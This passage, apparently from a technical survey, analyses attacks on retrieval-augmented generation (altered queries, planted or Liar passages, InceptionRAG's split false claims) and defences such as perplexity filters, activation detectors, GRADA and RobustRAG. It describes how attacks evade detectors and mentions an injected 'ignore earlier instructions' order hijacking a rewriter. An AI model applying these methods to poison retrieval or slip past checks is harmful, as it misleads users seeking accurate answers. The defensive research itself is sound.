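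None of these correlations is large. Squaring the highest, 0.40, gives 0.16, so a straight-line relationship with retrieval accounts for at most 16 percent of the variation in answer changes. But a modest correlation doesn't rule out a strong effect, because most answers don't change. Suppose rewording makes retrieval fail for 20 questions out of 100, and the generator loses 8 of those answers and 4 of the other 80. Failed retrieval then makes a lost answer eight times as likely, 40 percent against 5 percent, yet the correlation is only 0.43. The 12 questions where retrieval failed but the answer didn't change lower the correlation, and the model may have been able to answer some of them from memory.

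The study never gives the generator the original question with the passages retrieved for the reworded question, which is A(q, D′) in the earlier notation. This test would be easy to add and would measure how much the changed passages harm the answer directly, without relying on correlations.

The study's findings apply only loosely to attacks, because the rewordings had no target and the researchers kept the meaning roughly constant. Still, the oracle results suggest that a few misspelled or meaningless tokens do most of their damage by changing what the retriever returns, while longer and more natural additions can affect the generator even when retrieval succeeds. A defence that only protects retrieval would not prevent the second kind of damage.

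### Misleading and helpful passages together

An attacker who alters a query rarely controls all of the top-k passages, so the generator may receive passages that disagree. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) studied such conflicts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, using health questions such as whether a drug can treat eczema. They supplied the documents directly instead of retrieving them, which isolates the effect of wrong passages on the answer.

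The researchers used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments. People had written the helpful and harmful documents, and language models had written others to mislead. In the most effective type of misleading document, "Liar", the model writes an argument for a wrong answer from scratch. Another language model judged whether each response took the medically correct side. The table gives the percentage that did when the question was worded neutrally and came with one document.

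| Questions and generator | No document | Helpful | Harmful, written by people | Liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, GPT-4.1 | 86.3 | 95.3 | 70.3 | 19.2 |
| COVID-19, GPT-5 | 86.3 | 94.8 | 80.2 | 31.1 |
| COVID-19, Llama-3-8B | 90.8 | 91.2 | 57.9 | 19.2 |
| Other health, GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 | 4.4 |
| Other health, GPT-5 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Other health, Llama-3-8B | 81.6 | 93.9 | 38.3 | 0.4 |

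On general health questions, GPT-5, the newest generator in this section's studies, was barely more resistant to a Liar document than an 8-billion-parameter model. Later models may do better, but these results give no reason to assume that greater general capability makes a model resistant.

Being able to answer correctly without documents didn't protect the models either. Without documents, GPT-4.1 did about equally well on the COVID-19 questions and the others, but harmful documents misled it far more often on the others. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models more heavily against misinformation about the pandemic. If so, a model's resistance depends on whether its training covered the particular false claim, as well as on whether it can answer the question correctly.

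Adding a helpful document reduces the damage but does not remove it. On the general health questions, worded to lean towards the correct answer, GPT-4.1 answered 1.7 percent correctly when given a Liar document alone. Including a helpful document as well raised the share to 39.1 percent when it came before the Liar document and 45.0 percent when it came after. The researchers describe this as protection, but both results are far below the 92.5 percent that GPT-4.1 scored on the same questions with no documents.

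The ratio of helpful to misleading segments affects the answer more than their order does. When GPT-4.1 received eight helpful segments and two misleading ones, it scored 100 percent on the general health questions with neutral or favourable wording. When it received eight Liar segments and two helpful ones, it scored about 4 percent even with favourable wording.

In another test, an automatic reranker chose the ten segments from the full set of documents, and 92 to 94 percent of its choices were adversarial. The researchers take this as a sign that adversarial documents tend to rank highly. But the collection contained six adversarial documents for every helpful one, and over three quarters of all its documents were adversarial before any ranking. The test shows what happens when misinformation dominates a collection, a more extreme condition than most attackers could create by altering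 a query.

Su and colleagues kept one false passage in the prompt and found that adding genuine passages from the collection hardly improved scores, while scores recovered noticeably when they added passages written to support the correct answer. Genuine passages are often on the right subject without containing the answer, so they don't contradict the false one. In a separate test, providing only the genuine passage most similar to the question gave lower scores than providing no passage. This test largely isolates the missing-passage route, since the question was unaltered and the passage was true.

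If an altered query promotes one false passage but leaves several correct ones in place, a capable generator will often still answer correctly. If the query also pushes out the correct passages, nothing retrieved contradicts the false one, and retrieving more results won't necessarily help. The harm from promotion therefore depends heavily on displacement. Success@k doesn't measure displacement, so a study that reports only that metric omits a major influence on the answer.

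The health study also varied the wording of the questions, which isolates the disturbed-generator route. Some versions contained a false assumption, such as a claim that a doctor had recommended an ineffective treatment. With no documents, this wording lowered GPT-4.1's score on the general health questions from 88.9 to 66.7 percent (from 24 correct answers to 18). With a helpful document, it lowered the score only from 98.2 to 93.0 percent. Good passages can thus mask the effect of a manipulated question, just as a model's own knowledge can mask the effect of bad passages.

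### Training generators to resist bad context

Developers can also train a generator on examples with poor passages, so that it learns to answer correctly despite them. The simplest method pairs a question and its correct answer with a random or irrelevant passage. More elaborate methods change the loss. One of them, RAAT, gives the model a good passage and three kinds of bad context for the same question, and computes the loss for each. It then minimises

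L = L_max + w · (L_max − L_min)²,

where L_max and L_min are the highest and lowest of these losses and w is a weight. The first term improves the worst case, and the second narrows the gap between the worst case and the best.

The second term can reward the model for doing worse on a good passage. If the highest loss is 1.1, the lowest is 0.4 and w is 1, the total is 1.59. The model could reduce this to 1.1 without improving on bad passages, by letting its loss on the good one rise to 1.1. The self-teaching method for retrievers avoids a similar problem by holding the clean result constant.

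In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether such methods still help newer models. They trained several generators and tested them on four question sets, using the top five passages Contriever retrieved for each question. The table shows average exact match in percent for an older and a newer Llama model. IRM, the last method, penalises differences in loss between retrieval conditions.

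| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| Passage containing the answer, if retrieved | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| Top-ranked passage | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| Random passage from the search results | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Passage retrieved for another question | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| Mixture of high-ranked, low-ranked and random passages | 40.7 | 47.8 |
| RAAT | 40.6 | 44.3 |
| IRM | 46.7 | 46.9 |

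For Llama-2, IRM clearly outperformed the alternatives. For Llama-3, it did slightly worse than training on a random passage from the search results, and RAAT did worse still. Ding and colleagues conclude that elaborate training matters much less for stronger models, and suggest that the extra terms in the loss may interfere with learning from good passages. The example above shows one way this could happen.

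The study's headline figure overstates the trend. On TriviaQA, the gap between the best and worst of four training strategies, measured relative to the worst, shrank from 14.65 percent for Llama-2 to 4.36 percent for Llama-3, but those four don't include RAAT. When every method in the study is included, the gap for Llama-3 is 11.7 percent. The choice of method still mattered, though the best method was now a simple one.

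The gains over the untrained models also combine learning to handle bad passages with learning the expected answer format. Bad passages probably didn't mislead Llama-2 on nearly every question, despite its score of 2.2, because exact match rejects a correct answer given in a full sentence. Training on short answers would teach the model the expected format whatever passages it saw. The difference between training on passages with the answer and training on random ones is a better measure of the value of bad examples, and it was 2.3 points for Llama-3. In tests with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, those with up to 3 billion did better after training on passages with the answer, while larger ones did better after training on random passages.

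These experiments mainly address the missing-passage route. Their poor passages came from ordinary search errors, not from text written to deceive. *OpenDecoder* (2026) continues in this direction. During training, it replaces half of the retrieved passages with partly relevant and irrelevant ones, and it can also shuffle their order so that the model doesn't learn to rely on position.

Such training might help against DeRAG, whose targets are unrelated to the question, but it is less likely to help against a planted passage or a Liar document. A generator can learn to ignore irrelevant text, but a false passage on the right subject looks just like the evidence it has learned to use. Training against such passages would require examples of relevant, fluent passages that are wrong, and some way to tell that they are wrong, such as a second source or the model's own knowledge. Otherwise, the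 model could only learn to distrust relevant passages in general, which would defeat the purpose of retrieval.

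## Detecting altered queries and limiting their effect

Robust training can make the retriever and the generator less sensitive to bad input, but it does not change the attacker's query. An operator can also screen the query on arrival, rewrite it before the search, or check the retrieved passages before the generator reads them. Checking passages is harder when the attacker has changed only the query, because the system returns a genuine passage that is wrong for the question and there is no forged text to find.

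### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks queries to which a language model assigns a low probability. For a query of n tokens, the perplexity is

PPL = exp[ −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ],

where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. If every token in an eight-token question has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Five meaningless tokens at the end, each with a probability of 0.0001, raise it to about 140. In a 40-token question the same five tokens raise it only to about 22, so some filters score each token separately instead of averaging over the query.

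Wang and Yu measured how DeRAG, their evolutionary suffix attack, changes the perplexity of queries, and found almost no effect. The suffixes raised the average by about 0.04 on two collections and lowered it on the other two, in one case from 42.6 to 1.6 because a single unaltered query had scored about 3,000. These results are doubtful evidence that a perplexity filter would be useless, because most of the averages lie between 1.4 and 2.1. A perplexity of 1.45 means that a typical token had a probability of 0.69, and no ordinary language model could predict a string of unrelated words that well. One possible explanation is that the scoring model had access to each token while estimating that token's probability.

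Another measurement in the same paper suggests that the suffixes are easy to spot. Under a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from their context, the suffix tokens had an average negative log-probability of about 8.8, which corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 6,600. When Wang and Yu restricted the search to 500 tokens that were plausible at the end of the query according to BERT, the average fell to about 7.0, or 1 in 1,100. The restricted attack ranked its target first for 19 to 24 percent of queries, compared with 25 to 32 percent when it could use the whole vocabulary. An attacker can therefore make the suffixes somewhat more fluent with a modest drop in success rate, though they remain improbable. Many product codes, surnames and foreign words in honest queries are improbable too. Wang and Yu didn't set a threshold on this measure and count false alarms, so their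 results don't show how many attacks a filter would catch or how many honest queries it would flag.

The filter relies on added text looking unnatural, but in several attacks it does not. PIDP-Attack appends an ordinary English question, AIP uses a natural-sounding template, and some GGPP prefixes are little more than a person's name.

Wang and Yu also tested a detector built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on queries altered with DeRAG's short suffixes. It caught only 3 of 483 at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. The detector's AUROC of 0.20 doesn't support their conclusion that the altered queries are nearly indistinguishable from clean ones. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random altered query a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This detector tended to score altered queries lower than clean ones, and reversing its scores would give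 an AUROC of 0.80. The paper's citation suggests that the detector was designed to recognise machine-written text, and strings of unrelated words may look less machine-written than normal questions.

### Detecting a prefix from the encoder's activations

Hu and colleagues also tried to detect GGPP's prefixes from activity inside the encoder. They first corrupted GPT-J's internal states as it processed a question about a Nobel laureate, then restored them one at a time to see which ones mattered. The states at the laureate's name contributed strongly when the question had no prefix, but with a GGPP prefix that contribution disappeared from the attention and feed-forward parts of the network. This suggested that a classifier could recognise an attacked query from the activations it produces.

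They built two such classifiers. SATe uses the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other token, from all layers of the model. ACT uses only the last layer's vectors and feeds them into a logistic regression. For a query of n tokens, SATe uses L · H · n² numbers, where L is the number of layers and H is the number of attention heads per layer, while ACT uses d · n, where d is the length of each vector. For Mistral-7B, with queries padded to 105 tokens, that is about 11.3 million numbers for SATe and 430,080 for ACT. On an ordinary processor, SATe took 19 to 71 milliseconds per query and ACT took 1 to 3.

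For each of their four datasets, Hu and colleagues took 100 queries with GGPP prefixes and 100 control queries with prefixes of the same length, made from key words in the right passage. Without prefixes on the controls, a detector could have succeeded by flagging every query that had one. The researchers trained on 60 percent of the 200 queries, tested on the other 40 percent, and averaged ten runs. The table gives the range of AUROC over the four datasets, in percent.

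| Encoder | SATe | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 98.6–99.9 | 87.9–98.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.6–98.1 | 96.2–99.6 |
| Qwen-7B | 91.3–98.7 | 86.4–94.3 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 99.9–100 | 99.9–100 |

Both detectors did best on SFR-Embedding-Mistral, the only one of the four encoders trained for retrieval. The results are strong, but Hu and colleagues tested the detectors only on the attack used to train them. Each detector was trained on 120 examples, and even ACT had at least 430,080 weights. With so many weights and so few examples, a classifier can fit incidental differences between the two groups. The GGPP search started from words in the target passage, while the control prefixes came from the correct passage. The detectors may therefore have learned to detect a prefix that doesn't match the question's subject. If so, they could miss a DeRAG suffix and flag a user who asks about two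 people.

The false-alarm rate on ordinary queries is also unknown, because every control had a prefix and most real queries don't. Even a rate as low as the one on the controls could be a problem. On the IMDB questions with Mistral-7B, ACT's precision of 97.6 percent and recall of 96.2 percent imply that it flagged about 2.4 percent of the controls. At those rates, among 10,000 queries that included 10 attacks, it would catch nine or ten attacks and wrongly flag about 240 other queries.

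An attacker with the encoder's weights could also search for prefixes that evade the detector. A logistic regression has a gradient, so the attacker could add its output to GGPP's loss. Hu and colleagues demonstrate this kind of adaptation against a simpler defence, an instruction to the model to ignore irrelevant information. In their example, the instruction stopped a prefix optimised without it but not one optimised with it in place.

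Activation detectors and perplexity filters have an advantage over checks on the retrieved text because they examine only the query, so their results do not depend on whether the target passage is genuine or forged. However, activation detectors require access to the encoder's internal states, so an operator who buys embeddings from a provider cannot use them.

### Correcting or rewriting the query

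Spelling correction can undo most of the damage from ordinary typos, and it should also disrupt attacks that rely on broken word fragments, as some GGPP prefixes do. But most tokens in DeRAG's published suffixes are correctly spelled words and names, so a spell-checker would not change them. A poor spell-checker also damages clean queries.

Invisible characters are easier to deal with. Removing them from queries should disable the query side of RAG-Pull, an attack that uses them to steer programming assistants. This would do little harm to English queries, but Persian and several Indian scripts use some of these characters in normal spelling.

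In query rewriting, a language model restates the question and the retriever searches with the new wording. An optimised prefix or suffix depends on specific tokens in specific positions, so a rewriter that drops or replaces some of them should undo much of the effect. In the example of an encoder that averages token vectors, five added tokens gave the target a score of 0.97, against 0.93 for the right passage. Removing three of them would put the right passage back in front, 1.00 to 0.84.

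Query rewriting assumes that the rewriter can identify words the user didn't intend. It can probably discard a string of unrelated words, but nothing marks a second person's name, a template's request for affordable treatments, or a complete extra question as unintended. The rewriter is also a language model that processes the attacker's text, so a suffix containing an order to ignore earlier instructions might take control of the rewriting too.

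Neither Hu and colleagues nor Wang and Yu tested their attacks against a rewriter or a spell-checker. In the most relevant query-side result, AIP's template usually still worked after small random edits. This shows that an attack built on natural phrases can survive some rewording, although the edits weren't attempts to clean the query.

Attacks that plant passages can survive it even more easily. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a false claim between two passages. To make a system answer that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup, the attack plants one passage saying that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games and another saying that the same team won both competitions. Each passage opens with the user's question as a subject line and ends with the question's keywords as tags.

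The researchers wrote the passages for the original questions and then searched with five rewritten versions of each. Contriever retrieved both passages for every rewritten question from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and for 99.8 percent of those from MS MARCO. In a separate MS MARCO test without rewriting, it retrieved both for only 95.0 percent of questions, so the two tests probably used different questions. Contriever is also unusually easy to poison.

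The planted passages survived query rewriting because a faithful rewrite keeps the question's meaning, and the attacker had written them to match that meaning. When an attacker alters the query, a good rewrite works against the attack by restoring the original meaning, so InceptionRAG's result is little evidence that altered queries would survive rewriting. In attacks such as PIDP-Attack, a suffix added to the query and a planted passage contain the same question. The result does suggest that rewriting won't protect a system from these attacks unless the rewriter removes the suffix.

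Rewriting clean queries can also make retrieval worse. In the study by Perçin and colleagues, even GPT-4o's more formal rewordings slightly lowered recall. A prompt designed to help the search might do better, but it would still add a language model call to every query.

### Combining dense and keyword search

Hybrid retrieval runs a dense retriever and BM25 on the same query and merges their rankings. As a defence, it relies on the two methods failing in different ways. A suffix that moves the query's vector towards an unrelated passage won't raise that passage's BM25 score unless the suffix and the passage share words.

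A common way to merge the rankings is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each passage the score

1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are its two ranks. Suppose a suffix lifts the target to first place in the dense ranking while BM25 leaves it in 5,000th. Its score is 0.0166. If the right passage has fallen to 12th in the dense ranking but is second under BM25, it scores 0.0300 and finishes well ahead of the target.

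The target may still remain in the top ten, however. Any passage in the top 60 of both rankings would beat it, but a passage that came second in one and was absent from the other would not. Fusion is therefore better at keeping the right passage than at excluding the wrong one. This is still useful because a generator that sees both may choose correctly. The effect is the same whether or not the target is genuine.

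An attacker can respond by choosing words that help under both methods. GGPP's prefixes often contain the target's name or title, which raises the target in either ranking. DeRAG usually succeeded against BM25 alone, but Wang and Yu optimised each suffix for a single retriever and never tested it against a combination, so their results don't show how much harder it would be to attack both at once. Hybrid search may improve retrieval on clean queries, since BM25 finds rare names that dense retrievers miss. Its main drawback is that it needs a second index.

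### Reranking by agreement between passages

An ordinary reranker scores each passage against the query, which helps little when the attacker has written the passage to match the query. *GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) also compares the passages with each other. It assumes that planted passages closely resemble the query but share less content with the genuine passages than those tend to share with each other.

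Their method retrieves ten passages, treats each as a node in a graph, and gives the link between passages i and j the weight

wᵢⱼ = max{ 0, s(i, j) − α · [ s(i, q) + s(j, q) ] },

where s is a similarity score, q is the query and α is 0.4. The second term penalises passages for resembling the query. Suppose that two genuine passages have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and of 0.5 and 0.4 to the query. The link between them has a weight of 0.44. A planted passage with a similarity of 0.9 to the query and 0.5 to each genuine passage has no links at all, because the penalty exceeds 0.5 in both cases.

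The scores then spread through the graph as in PageRank, the algorithm that Google used to rank web pages. At each step, every passage sends 85 percent of its score to its neighbours in proportion to the weights and receives a small fixed amount. With only these three passages, the two genuine ones end up with scores of 0.33 each and the planted one with 0.05. GRADA keeps the top five of the ten passages.

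Zheng and colleagues tested this with Contriever, using 100 questions from each of three collections and one planted passage per question. The table shows results for GPT-3.5 under PoisonedRAG, which plants a passage written for each question. Each cell lists, in order, the percentage of responses with the attacker's answer, exact match under attack, and exact match without an attack. Keyword aggregation is a different kind of defence, in which the model generates an answer from each passage separately.

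| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 / 32.3 / 64.3 | 55.7 / 33.3 / 58.6 | 46.5 / 41.0 / 76.0 |
| BGE reranker | 56.6 / 36.3 / 68.0 | 46.5 / 43.5 / 64.7 | 34.0 / 55.0 / 78.3 |
| GRADA | 10.0 / 51.0 / 50.0 | 3.0 / 58.0 / 62.0 | 8.5 / 71.5 / 75.3 |
| Keyword aggregation | 11.0 / 62.5 / 68.3 | 2.0 / 54.0 / 48.0 | 3.0 / 60.0 / 59.0 |

GRADA stopped most of the attacks, added only about 0.05 seconds per query, and caused no noticeable loss on clean queries from Natural Questions and MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, it lowered clean exact match by 14 points. Those questions need facts from several passages, which may cover different topics and so have few links between them. All four attacks in the main tests came from earlier work, so none was designed to evade GRADA. An attacker could try to evade it by copying sentences from genuine passages into the planted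 one.

GRADA also works only if the malicious passages are a minority. PoisonedRAG normally plants five passages per question, but Zheng and colleagues reduced this to one. They argue that an operator could merge near-identical passages first. That seems reasonable for copies, but not for five differently worded texts.

GRADA's effect on an altered query depends on which passages the query retrieves. DeRAG promotes one unrelated passage. If most of the other nine are still about the user's question, that passage will have few links and GRADA may well remove it, even though it is genuine. But a prefix containing another person's name can bring in several passages about that person. Suppose these have a similarity of 0.85 to one another, 0.5 to the right passage and 0.75 to 0.8 to the altered query, while the right passage has a similarity of 0.6 to the query. The wrong passages would keep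 their links, with weights of about 0.23 to 0.25, while the right passage would lose all of its links and GRADA would discard it. Reordering also cannot recover the right passage if the altered query has pushed it out of the first ten.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG (Xiang et al., 2024) limits the influence of any single passage. The generator answers the question separately from each retrieved passage. The system then extracts keywords from these answers, keeps the ones that occur often enough, and uses them to produce the final response. If three of five passages give a museum's opening date as 1998, one gives 2004 and one doesn't mention it, the system keeps only 1998. When the attacker controls at most m passages and a keyword needs support from more than m, the system keeps a false keyword only if at least one genuine passage also supports it.

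In tests by Zheng and colleagues, keyword aggregation reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate to between 2 and 11 percent. On clean queries, it also lowered GPT-3.5's exact match by about 11 points on Natural Questions and 17 on MS MARCO. The method can discard a right answer that appears in only one passage, just as it can discard a wrong one. Responses took 12.6 seconds on average, compared with about 1 second for GRADA, because the generator ran once per passage. The accuracy figures call for some caution because keyword aggregation scored higher on Natural Questions under attack (54.0) than without an attack (48.0).

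HotpotQA often requires the model to combine passages, so the loss should be largest there. GPT-3.5 improved on it by 4 points, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 56.7 to 34.0. Zhang and colleagues found a marked loss on HotpotQA with HODOR, a similar defence that takes a majority vote over the separate answers. But HODOR reduced InceptionRAG's success, because a model that reads the two halves of the false claim separately can't combine them.

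Voting can outweigh one genuine but irrelevant passage, which will usually produce no answer or an isolated wrong one. It fails if an altered query retrieves several passages about the same wrong subject, or if it displaces the passages that would have supported the right answer. Voting is also weaker against altered queries because every call to the generator includes the altered question. A PIDP-Attack suffix puts the attacker's question in all five calls, so agreement among them supports the attacker's answer. RobustRAG's limit on the number of corrupted passages does not protect against corruption of the question itself.

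### Filters that look for poison

Other defences try to find and remove planted passages. Zhang and colleagues tested five such filters against PoisonedRAG and InceptionRAG, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the generator and two planted passages per question. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions for which the system produced the attacker's answer.

| Filter | What it removes | PoisonedRAG | InceptionRAG |
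|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 32.3 | 88.0 |
| AVFilter | Passages that receive unusually high attention from the generator | 16.7 | 72.3 |
| FilterRAG | Passages packed with words from the query | 3.4 | 40.6 |
| MIS | Passages that contradict the largest consistent group | 20.1 | 56.5 |
| RAGForensics | Passages that a language model judges likely to mislead | 9.2 | 48.0 |
| RAGDefender | Passages that form an unusually similar group | 1.0 | 28.9 |

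The comparison somewhat favours InceptionRAG, which could try up to 25 variants per question and adapt them when a filter blocked the answer. Even so, the filters clearly work less well when no single passage states the false claim. A genuine passage gives them even less to detect. For example, a true statement about George Munroe's honours doesn't contradict one about Doug Atkins's, and nobody has packed it with words from the query.

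Xu and colleagues identify a similar gap in their survey. Many defences at and after retrieval assume that poisoned text is anomalous or easy to separate from the rest, while newer attacks use fluent passages that fit the collection. Query manipulation is the extreme case because the target passage already belongs to the collection, so it would also pass checks on where a document came from.

The filters also rely on opposite assumptions about similar passages. RAGDefender removes passages that closely resemble one another because it treats them as planted, while GRADA keeps them because it treats them as genuine. Either assumption can be right for a particular number of planted passages, but an operator doesn't know that number in advance. When the query has been altered, the similar passages may be genuine ones about either the right subject or the wrong one.

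A better check for a genuine passage would be whether it answers the user's question. A reranker or a language model could reject the Munroe passage because the question is about Atkins. But if the attacker has added Munroe's name to the query, the passage matches part of the text that the checker receives, so the check works best on the original question. If the change happens in a relay or a template, an operator might be able to get the original, for example by having the user's app send the typed question separately and sign it so that a relay can't alter it unnoticed. When only the altered query reaches the system, the check depends on how well a rewriter can recover what the user meant to ask.
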